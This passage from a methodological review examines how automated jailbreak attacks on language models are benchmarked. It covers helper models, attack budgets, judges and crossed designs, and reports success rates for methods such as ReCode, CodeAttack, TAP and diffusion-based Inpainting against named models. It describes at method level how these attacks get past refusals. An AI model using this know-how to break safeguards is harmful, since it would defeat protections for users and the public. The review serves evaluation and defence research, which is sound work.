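| ReNeLLM | Yes | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

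On average, BoN beat every attack that used a helper model except ReNeLLM, and CodeAttack did even better with only eight prompts. ReNeLLM's lead is not due to the helper alone, because people wrote its scenarios.

The choice of attack also changed which target looked safer. Under TAP, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, looked far more robust than GPT-4o. Under BoN, GPT-4o looked more robust, and under CodeAttack the two looked similar. With 200 requests, chance is unlikely to explain the differences under TAP and BoN.

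He and colleagues suggest that helpers did badly on the gpt-oss models partly because these models refuse in such uniform terms that an attack can learn little from their replies. They offer this explanation for another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, but it also fits TAP, whose search relies on differences between the replies. BoN and the templates do not use the replies, so uniform refusals don't make them less effective.

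The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of calls. The next table gives the average success rate over the same five targets on the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | PAIR | BoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 29.8% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 78.6% |

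After five calls, TAP and PAIR were both ahead of BoN, but after 100 calls BoN had overtaken them. A helper that starts with a sensible strategy has an advantage when calls are scarce, but random changes can overcome that advantage with enough calls.

Two design choices probably put the helpers at a disadvantage. A seven-billion-parameter model is a weak helper by current standards, and Panfilov and colleagues found that success rises with the helper's ability. The researchers also ran PAIR as a single chain of up to 100 revisions, although short streams suit it better. The results show that simple methods can match a small helper, but a strong one might do much better.

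Counting only target calls also leaves out other work. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request, but it also needed an average of 17.5 helper calls. PAIR needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 helper calls. ReNeLLM may reword a request several times before sending it to the target, because a filter rejects versions that no longer seem harmful. He et al. therefore report the two kinds of call separately. Neither count includes the work of the people who wrote the templates.

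Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, a helper of the same size, changed most average success rates by only a few points. One exception was AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly combines and rewrites its best prompts. With Qwen as the helper, it succeeded on 65% of JailbreakBench requests against GPT-4o and 26% against Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral, it succeeded on 18% and 50%, so changing only the helper reversed the order of the two targets. The 65% may be partly a fluke of one run, because on HarmBench the two targets tied at 29.5% with Qwen, though Llama 3.1 8B again looked weaker with Mistral.

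### Attacks that draw useful answers

An earlier comparison was more favourable to helpers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 requests and a single judge. The two most effective were PAIR and PAP, which both use a helper. Two versions of GCG also worked on GPT-3.5, but not on the two newer models, possibly because developers had trained them to resist GCG's suffixes.

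The judge in this study, also called StrongREJECT, grades how useful an answer would be to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer scores close to zero even if the target did not refuse. Most methods scored far below their published success rates. Souly and colleagues attribute much of the difference to older judges, which often gave full credit for any answer that was not a refusal. On 1,361 answers with human labels, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases overrated them by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

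They also found that many jailbreaks make the target less capable. To separate ability from willingness, they applied the same 37 methods to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the plain requests. The methods that most often got past other models' refusals tended to draw worse answers from Dolphin. Prompts in unusual encodings seemed especially likely to do this. CipherChat's high score in the test by He and colleagues may therefore include many answers of little use, because Llama Guard classifies answers by whether they are unsafe and doesn't measure how useful they are.

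The StrongREJECT comparison did not give every method the same number of calls to the target model. PAIR revises its prompt until something works, while a method that translates the request produces one prompt. Some of PAIR's lead could come from the extra attempts.

No single method averaged more than 0.74 on any target. Picking the best method for each request after the fact raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Taking the best of 37 attempts would raise the average in any case, but an increase this large also suggests that different methods succeeded on different requests.

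### Newer targets and the value of rewording

A second experiment in *Fair ASR* gave each attack the same budget of 20 target calls per request and used a stricter judge. It covered the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and GPT-4o counted an answer as a success only if it earned the highest score. The targets included three closed models from 2025 and early 2026. ReCode is He and colleagues' own attack. The helper rewords the request once in less alarming terms, then a program adds random changes and inserts the text into a template based on computer code.

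| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| BoN | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The simple attacks did far worse on these models. The stricter judge explains little of this drop for CodeAttack, which always sends the same eight prompts. CodeAttack's success rate against gpt-oss-120b on the same requests was 82% with the old judge and 76% with the new one. More likely, the newer models resist this kind of template better. BoN's decline is harder to interpret because it also had only a fifth of its earlier budget.

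ReCode gives the clearest evidence of what a helper can add. When the researchers put the original requests into five code templates without rewording them, the success rate averaged 7% on the three closed models. The full attack averaged 46% after the same number of calls. The version without rewording also lacked the random changes, but removing only those changes lowered the full attack's success rate by just 11 points over 20 calls. Most of the gain therefore came from the helper's rewording, even though the helper was a small model.

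On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the template seemed to make ReCode less effective. Without the template, ReCode succeeded on 57% of requests instead of 46%, and the provider's filter blocked 15% of calls instead of 40%. The difference in success could be due to chance, but the drop in blocked calls suggests that the code format made the attack easier to detect.

Although TAP and ReNeLLM used the same helper, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked the safest of the three targets under TAP and the weakest under ReNeLLM. The two attacks had almost equal average success rates, at about 35%, but the answers TAP obtained scored 0.43 on the StrongREJECT scale, compared with 0.33 for ReNeLLM. An attack like ReNeLLM, which relies on ready-made scenarios, may get past as many refusals as a more flexible one but obtain less useful answers.

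### Diffusion models as attackers

Most helpers depend on written instructions that suggest which tactics to try. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built attackers that need no such instructions. These attackers still count as helpers because they are language models that write prompts.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, so it can also complete a text whose ending is already written. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke et al., 2025) uses this ability in an attack called Inpainting. The attacker supplies the answer they want from the target, and the diffusion model fills in a prompt that might have come before it. The attacker never asks the model to write a jailbreak, so it has no such request to refuse. The model also needs no access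 to the target while it writes.

The table compares Inpainting with three other attacks on Llama 3 8B and on three versions of that model trained in different ways to resist attacks.

| Attack | No extra defence | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PAIR | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| BoN | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

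BoN broke the version with circuit breakers far more often than the version with latent adversarial training, while GCG and PAIR broke the second more often. Inpainting succeeded in nearly every case. These rates also depend on how many prompts each attack could try.

This first paper mainly aimed to make attacks more efficient. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that helpers like those in PAIR and TAP bias the attack because they need handwritten prompts to specify a strategy. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), starts with a diffusion model that proposes prompts for each request. A judge scores the target's answers, and training makes the diffusion model more likely to write prompts like those whose answers scored well. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

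Both methods remove the influence of handwritten strategies but introduce other influences. In the analysis by Lüdke and colleagues, Inpainting's success depends on the chance that a single sampled prompt works, which depends on how often such prompts occur together with the desired answer in the model's training text. A tactic that is rare in that text will be rare among the samples, so Inpainting has the same coverage problem as Gopher's list of questions, with the training text taking the place of the instructions. Someone also has to choose the answer that the model works back from.

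IHO's results also depend on the preferences of the judge used to train it. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, training will steer the attacker towards prompts that produce it. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since they used StrongREJECT both for training and as their main judge. They checked the results with the HarmBench classifier and with people. The human check showed that automatic judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 10% into about 31%. When people judged the answers, IHO still did considerably better than the strongest competing attack.

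AdvPrompter also does without instructions, but it uses an ordinary language model instead of a diffusion model. Limbach and colleagues found that ordinary models worked in their own procedure too, though less well than diffusion models. For a tester, a diffusion attacker is useful mostly because its bias differs from that of PAIR or TAP.

### People and programs on the same targets

*The Attacker Moves Second* contains the closest recent comparison of human and automated testers, though it covers prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The automated search and the human competition had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a model. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

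This comparison favours the human side. Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, and a success by any one of them counted, while the search was run only once. The researchers note that its results vary widely between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. The search did reasonably well against individuals. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two participants.

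The search tried many languages, formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. One would expect this from a helper that learned from published text, and it suggests that people are more likely to come up with new tactics. The researchers did not report how many of the human tactics were new, so the study cannot confirm this.

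Success rates per human attempt can also mislead. In one pair of challenges with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with a detector called PromptGuard. A defence is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the challenges probably attracted different participants or the participants improved with practice.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite result. They analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges at Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Successful manual attacks were often faster.

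The users chose their own methods, and those who could write an automated attack were probably more skilled. How the researchers sorted the data may also have widened the gap. They began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, which put people who soon gave up in the manual group. "Automated" also covers any script, including one that tries thousands of variations without a language model, so the result is better evidence about persistence than about helper models.

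### When disagreement reveals a blind spot

Overall success rates usually do not show what a helper has missed. Suppose a helper and a template each succeed on 40 of 100 requests. The template adds nothing if those are the same 40, but if only ten overlap, it reveals 30 failures in the target that the helper missed. Testers therefore need the results for each request, unless the overall rates are so far apart that the two attacks must differ on many requests.

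Against gpt-oss-120b, CodeAttack succeeded on 83.5% of the HarmBench requests and TAP on 22.5%, so for at least 61% of the requests, CodeAttack's template worked and TAP's helper model did not. A lack of attempts cannot explain TAP's lower rate, since it had up to 100 calls and CodeAttack only eight. A lenient judge is also an unlikely explanation, because CodeAttack still succeeded on 76% of the JailbreakBench requests and TAP on 31% under the stricter judge.

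The helper was also able to write prompts that worked. In ReNeLLM, the same helper succeeded on 97% of the HarmBench requests once the procedure supplied ready-made scenarios. Most likely, TAP's instructions and search did not lead the helper to the tactics that would have worked. Other testers could run the same check by giving the helper a tactic that succeeded elsewhere. If the helper then succeeds, it was able to use the tactic but had not come up with it. If it still fails, a more capable helper may be necessary.

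Results can also differ for reasons other than a blind spot in the helper. GCG may succeed because it can read the target's weights, which customers of a closed model cannot do. A crowd of human testers may succeed because it makes far more attempts. If the helper refused to write a prompt, its failure on that request is not evidence about its coverage. A tester should rule out these explanations, and confirm that the other attack's successes are real, before concluding that the helper has a blind spot.

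Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence, even when the attacks work in very different ways. Against the MixAT version of Llama 3 8B, GCG, PAIR and BoN all had success rates of 1% or 2%. A tester who ran only those three would have had good reason to call the model robust, but Inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests.

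## Published evaluations: what they report, and designs that separate helper from target

Readers of a published success rate usually cannot repeat the test with another helper or another kind of attack, so they have to judge the figure from what the testers disclosed about their method. Reviews of published studies have found many gaps in these descriptions, but have looked more closely at judges, requests and random variation than at helpers.

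### Reviews of published studies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* reviews 76 red-teaming papers found by searching major AI, language and computing venues in June 2025. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five defined harm in their own terms and 23 gave no definition. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or let the judge model decide what was harmful. The review recorded each paper's requests, judge and measures of success, but not its helper, so it cannot show how often papers name the helper they used.

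They also had eight judges mark the same 1,040 answers to a gradient attack. One researcher's labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look weaker, at 4.4% against 1.9%, mainly because it missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look weaker, at 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. This reversal came entirely from the judges, since the answers were identical. Changing the helper can also reverse a ranking, but the cause is harder to identify because the prompts and answers change too.

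*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small samples and undocumented settings make many comparisons unreliable. Common test sets contain 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use subsets as small as 40, often without explaining how they were chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two targets with attack success rates of 45% and 55% on that many requests may be equally robust.

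A larger sample reduces this error but not the helper's influence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. A helper that was better at attacking one of the models would still bias the comparison, and the narrow margin would make the result look more certain than it was.

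Beyer and colleagues also ran one gradient attack against Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable settings. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the message format recommended by the model's developer, Meta, and 85% of the time with the default format in a popular software library. With Meta's format, storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced the rate to 71%, and removing the standing instruction reduced it to 47%. These settings belong to the target, so they can also affect tests that use a helper. Two laboratories that name the same target may therefore be testing slightly different systems.

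### A study of unstable success rates

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, argue that the success rate is itself unstable. They begin with an attack whose published success rate is 80%, but a prompt they made with it worked in only five of ten attempts. These figures are compatible because the 80% is the attack's success rate on a closed model, while the five in ten is how often one finished prompt worked on an open model. An attack can succeed on 80% of requests with prompts that each work half the time, because it only has to succeed once per request.

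Their main experiment tested a different kind of repetition, counting a jailbreak only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row instead of once. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they made the judge's verdicts consistent by setting its temperature to zero, so it came from the judge and does not show that the prompts had stopped working on the target. The stricter rule is also not necessarily more accurate, because a judge that recognises a real jailbreak 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

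The size of the experiment is unclear. The main text mentions ten prompts, but an appendix calculates the margins of error from 1,000, even though JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, has only 100 harmful requests. At five runs per prompt, a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of at least 11 points with ten prompts and about one point with 1,000.

Three of the four attacks in the study by Monteuuis and colleagues need a helper, but the study's table of models lists only targets and judges. They also propose a minimum checklist for papers that report success rates. It covers repetitions and the judge's temperature but not the helper, so a paper could meet it without naming the model that wrote its prompts.

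An outdated helper is less of a problem when researchers name it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as PAIR's helper. GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three helpers that Chao and colleagues compared, so readers can tell that the 2026 results may understate what PAIR can do.

### What developers disclose about their attackers

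A developer can disclose which helper model wrote the prompts, how often it refused, how many attempts it had and what instructions it followed. In system cards, the documents AI companies publish about new models, the detail given with the main results ranges from a stated number of attempts to a general description of the attackers.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for 200-attempt campaigns that used reinforcement learning, and that Gray Swan's Shade attacked Claude models. Reflection AI's report on Beam also names Shade and its limit of 200 attempts. These details make the results easier to interpret, but a product name does not fully identify a helper, because a company can change the model behind it.

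OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card's summary, it cites internal and external tests, a check against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and new automated attacks by "our latest internal red-teaming attackers". That phrase does not identify the helper or give its budget, refusal rate or instructions. It also doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same attackers. If the older model faced weaker ones, comparing attack success rates directly would understate the improvement.

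OpenAI has described one of its attackers, GPT-Red, in more detail. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing real failures, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their task. OpenAI reports that the trained attacker can break nearly all the models it faces. Such training should make refusals by the helper rare. But a target trained against GPT-Red might resist its style of attack better than others, so a developer should also disclose whether the attacker was used to train the target.

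The source of the prompts matters just as much when the developer reports refusals. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. If the developer keeps only the prompts that broke the older model, that model fails on all of them and the newer one on about 10%. OpenAI's figures could reflect a real improvement, this selection effect, or both.

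Tests can also change between system cards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. Such updates are necessary, but a difference between the figures in two cards may then come from the tests as well as the models. Running the older model on the new test solves this. Anthropic did so when it introduced a multi-turn test on election integrity for Claude Opus 5, and Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8.

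Developers have a good reason to keep attack instructions private, since other people could use them. That reason hardly applies to a helper's refusal rate or the number of attempts, which developers could publish without revealing any prompts.

### Two helpers and two targets

Testers can make the helper's influence visible by running several helpers against every target. The figures in this table are invented.

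| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Helper 2 | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 40% | 42.5% |

Target A looks safer by 20 percentage points with helper 1, while target B looks safer by 15 points with helper 2. Averaged across the two helpers, the targets differ by only 2.5 points. A reader who saw only the averages would think the targets were about equally robust and would not know that their ranking depended on the helper.

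Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the helper depends on the target. Switching from helper 1 to helper 2 raises the success rate by 40 points on target A but only 5 points on target B. The size of the interaction is the difference between these effects:

(60 − 20) − (45 − 40) = 35 percentage points

If there were no interaction, the gap between the two targets' rates would be the same with either helper. Whether a small interaction appears can depend on the scale, since equal gaps in percentage points may be unequal in logits. If switching helpers reverses the targets' ranking, the interaction appears on both scales.

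The average also contains an assumption about who attacks. Equal weights would suit a population in which half of all attackers use each helper. If a share w of attackers use helper 1, the expected success rates in per cent are

target A: 60 − 40w

target B: 45 − 5w

The two expected rates are equal when w = 3/7, or about 43%. Target A has the lower rate when more than that share of attackers use helper 1, and target B has the lower rate otherwise. An average is therefore useful when testers know roughly which tools attackers use, but they rarely know this.

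The table still shows that target A resists helper 1 better than target B does, but resists helper 2 less well. If the judge is right, the worst-case success rate is at least 60% for target A and at least 45% for target B. These lower bounds cannot rank the two targets, and the table does not support a general claim that either is safer.

Even an attacker limited to these two helpers might do better against target B. Together, the helpers could break 60% to 80% of requests on target A and 45% to 85% on target B, depending on how much their successes overlap. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. If testers publish the result for each request, readers can calculate the overlap.

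They should also check whether chance could explain the reversal. With 100 requests for each pair of models, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points and the 15-point gap one of about 14, so both gaps are probably real. With only 50 requests, the margins grow to about 18 and 19 points, so the 15-point lead with helper 2 could be due to chance.

### Crossed tests in practice

*MUSE* (2026) contains a small crossed test of this kind. The researchers replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek as the helper and kept the same 50 requests and six targets. The table gives average success rates by the study's stricter measure. Violent Durian is another multi-turn attack.

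| Attack procedure | GPT-4o as helper | DeepSeek as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 25% | 69% |
| PAIR | 69% | 83% |
| Violent Durian | 25% | 40% |

The choice of helper affected both the overall success rate and how the procedures compared. With GPT-4o as the helper, Crescendo was 44 points behind PAIR and level with Violent Durian. With DeepSeek, it was only 14 points behind PAIR and well ahead of Violent Durian. This supports Panfilov and colleagues' suggestion that Crescendo needs a particularly good helper.

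The effect on Crescendo also varied between targets, and it was statistically significant on four of the six. Significance on some targets but not others is only weak evidence of an interaction, because similar effects can fall on either side of the threshold. Comparing the sizes of the effects directly, as in the 35-point calculation above, would be a better test, but it would be imprecise with only 50 requests. The researchers present the experiment as a check on sensitivity, not a full estimate.

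The main drawback of crossing helpers with targets is the cost. Three helpers, five targets, 100 requests and PAIR's limit of 90 prompts could require

3 × 5 × 100 × 90 = 135,000

calls to the targets. The results also apply only to the helpers tested. Three helpers from one family may all miss the same weaknesses, so models from different developers would usually be a better choice.

### Reference targets of known weakness

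An easier addition is to test every helper on a few reference targets whose weaknesses testers already know. Kaur recommends this positive control. Suppose a helper jailbreaks a new model on 5% of requests. If it succeeds on 80% with a weak reference target, it can clearly write working jailbreaks. If it succeeds on only 8% there, the helper or its settings have probably failed, and the 5% is poor evidence that the new model is robust.

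The reference target must not be too weak. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent Vicuna harmful requests in their original wording, up to 80 times each, and 98% of them succeeded. All four attacks that used a helper did worse on Vicuna with the same number of calls, so a 75% success rate on this target doesn't show that the helper added anything. Repeating the requests worked for only 27% of them on Llama 3.1 8B and 9% on Llama 2, which leaves a good helper more room to improve the result. Several reference targets of different difficulty would therefore give more information than one.

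Open models make good reference targets because their weights stay the same. A laboratory that replaces its helper can run the old and new helpers on an open model to see whether the new helper is stronger. But it cannot correct its other results by subtracting the difference. Suppose target B in the invented table is the reference, and the laboratory tests target A with helper 1 one year and helper 2 the next. The rate on A rises by 40 points and the rate on B by 5. Subtracting would suggest that A had become 35 points weaker, although A had not changed. To avoid this mistake, the laboratory would have to run both helpers on A.

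### Recording the helper's refusals

*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* used a separate judge instruction to classify each of the helper's messages as a refusal or a real attempt. This adds a judge call for every message, which usually takes a modest amount of compute compared with the attack itself.

A tester who has these records can report how much the refusals might matter. Suppose a helper refuses to write attacks for 40 of 100 requests, and the target complies with 18 of the other 60. The usual success rate, counted over all 100 requests, is 18%. If the helper had cooperated on every request and its other prompts had stayed the same, the rate could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The 30% rate on the attempted requests is a fair estimate of that rate only if the target would have complied with the refused requests equally often.

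A helper may end the conversation without attacking or refusing outright, so counting only outright refusals misses some failures. *ATTCK-R* reports a completion rate, the share of requests for which the helper wrote a usable attack. This rate does not measure how good the attacks were.

### Equal budgets in CASCADE

Luo and Han designed CASCADE mainly to compare defences, but it also shows how much testers can control about an attack. They divided 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of target calls per request, so attacks with more variants could repeat each one fewer times. PAP, for example, had 80 calls, enough to try each of its 40 techniques twice. They counted a request as broken if any call succeeded.

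In every group, they also sent the original requests without any attack, using the same number of calls. The next table shows the success rates without an attack on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

| Calls per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Average over six targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 22.7% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 30.0% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 34.3% |
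| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 36.8% |

The larger budget alone raised the success rate by 40 points on Vicuna and by four points on GPT-4o. An unequal budget can therefore distort one comparison badly and hardly affect another. Because budgets in CASCADE differ between groups, readers can compare attacks within a group but should be cautious about comparing attacks across groups.

Giving each attack the same budget does not control for the helper model. The attacks that used a language model had 80 calls each, but they did not all use the same helper. The table shows three of these attacks.

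| Attack | Helper | Vicuna | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Vicuna-13B | 75% | 33% | 36% | 17% |
| PAP | Llama 3 70B | 70% | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| ReNeLLM | Vicuna-13B | 91% | 91% | 87% | 12% |
| Plain request | None | 98% | 27% | 11% | 9% |

Under TAP, Vicuna looks much weaker than Llama 3.1 8B, and under PAP it looks much more robust. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. But TAP and PAP differ in their procedure as well as their helper, so the results do not show which caused the reversal. PAP's helper was a larger model from the same family as Llama 3.1 8B, which may have made its prompts better suited to that target. A tester would have to run both procedures with both helpers to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the helper.

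This problem matters less for Luo and Han's main purpose, because they compared each attack's success rate with and without a defence, using the same helper both times. But a different helper might have written prompts that the defence handled better or worse.

Controlled conditions are harder to maintain on commercial models. Luo and Han left out the most advanced closed models partly because attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs, and partly because providers may tighten their filters for accounts that repeatedly break the rules. If a tester ran helper 1 before helper 2, helper 2 might face stricter filters and look weaker. Alternating would spread this effect more evenly between the helpers.

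Testers can also follow He and colleagues in counting the helper's calls separately and reporting the success rate at several budgets.

### A final judge outside the attack

A separate judge should decide the final success rate, because the judge used during an attack influences which prompts the helper tries next. CASCADE used GPT-OSS-20B to guide TAP's search and the HarmBench classifier to score the results afterwards.

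Monteuuis and colleagues found that randomness in the judge during the attack made little difference to PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. For Best-of-N, it changed the success rate by up to 30 points when the larger of their two judges both guided the search and scored the results. They suggest that using one model for both roles made the noise worse.

An outside judge requires at least one extra call per answer and may share the first judge's errors. *What Counts as Attack Success?* recommends checking judges against a small sample of human labels, reporting the exact instructions and cut-off, and considering more than one judge when comparing models.

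A later check also cannot make up for attempts that the attack never made. Suppose the inside judge wrongly reports a success after 10 of 90 prompts. The attack stops, the outside judge rejects the answer, and the other 80 prompts go unused. The target then looks safer than it might have with the full budget. Running every attack to its limit would avoid this problem but require many more prompts.

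### One frozen set of prompts for every target

A tester can also collect prompts in advance and send the same ones to every target. The helper then can't adapt to each target or get luckier against one than another. *Jailbreak Distillation* builds such fixed sets from existing attacks, using 200 requests from HarmBench and four small open "development models" (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B).

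For the single-prompt version, the program runs four attacks, including TAP and PAP, against each of four development models and pools the resulting prompts. It then counts how many of those models each prompt jailbreaks. One selection rule keeps the 500 prompts with the highest counts. Testers send these prompts unchanged to new targets.

The table compares ways of selecting prompts. The third column gives the share of pairs of targets, out of ten new ones, whose success rates had non-overlapping confidence intervals. The last column gives the share of the original requests still represented among the selected prompts.

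| Selection rule | Average success rate | Pairs clearly separated | Requests represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

The prompt set with the highest success rate was the worst at separating the targets, because prompts that break nearly every model don't distinguish between them. Selecting prompts for each request in turn was better for comparing targets, but it found fewer failures overall.

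The researchers also tested whether the set was biased towards the families of the development models. When they rebuilt it without the two Llama models, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. When they rebuilt it without Gemma, the rate on Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.2% to 88.6%, and that model moved one place in the ranking. They conclude that there is "no evidence of significant bias" towards these families.

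This test cannot rule out a bias that all versions of the set share. The process started with prompts that the helpers were likely to write. The attacks then adapted these prompts to small open models, and the selection rule favoured those that broke several of these models. Prompts that exploit a weakness found only in a large closed model would therefore be unlikely to reach the final set. Removing one family of development models leaves the helpers and most of this process unchanged. Rebuilding the set with different helpers and comparing the rankings would test the helpers' influence more directly.

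One result suggests that a frozen set of prompts can make a target look safer than it is. Only 7.0% of the prompts in the set jailbroke a version of Llama 3 8B that appears to use circuit breakers, and it ranked as the safest target. In the experiments with diffusion models described earlier, Inpainting had a success rate of 100% on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the tests differed in their number of attempts and other settings, but the frozen set probably contained few prompts of the kind that break this model.

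Rankings can also change when the program builds a new set of prompts the same way. The researchers made a second set that contained none of the original prompts and compared how the two sets ranked ten targets. Four of the 45 pairs of targets changed order. A small difference in rank may therefore depend on which prompts were in the set.

Frozen prompts do not guarantee identical answers either. Monteuuis and colleagues repeatedly sent harmless prompts to two Claude models at a temperature of zero. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Many of the differences may have been trivial, but testers should still sample several answers to each prompt.

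A frozen set of prompts is easy to reuse, but it becomes less informative once developers have trained their models on it. *Jailbreak Distillation* makes it easy to build a replacement from newer models and attacks, but a laboratory that wants to measure progress then has to run its older targets on the new set too. The paper describes the method as a complement to red teaming, because running a fixed list of prompts is not a search for a new model's weaknesses.

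### What to look for in a reported rate

Before relying on a reported success rate, a reader should look for:

- the name and version of the helper, and whether the target trained on its prompts
- how often the helper refused or failed to write a usable attack
- the number of target calls per request, and whether one success was enough
- separate results for at least one other helper or kind of attack
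- the same helper's success rate on a target of known weakness
- the judge that decided the final count, and its error rates on answers labelled by people
- the number of requests and the margin of error
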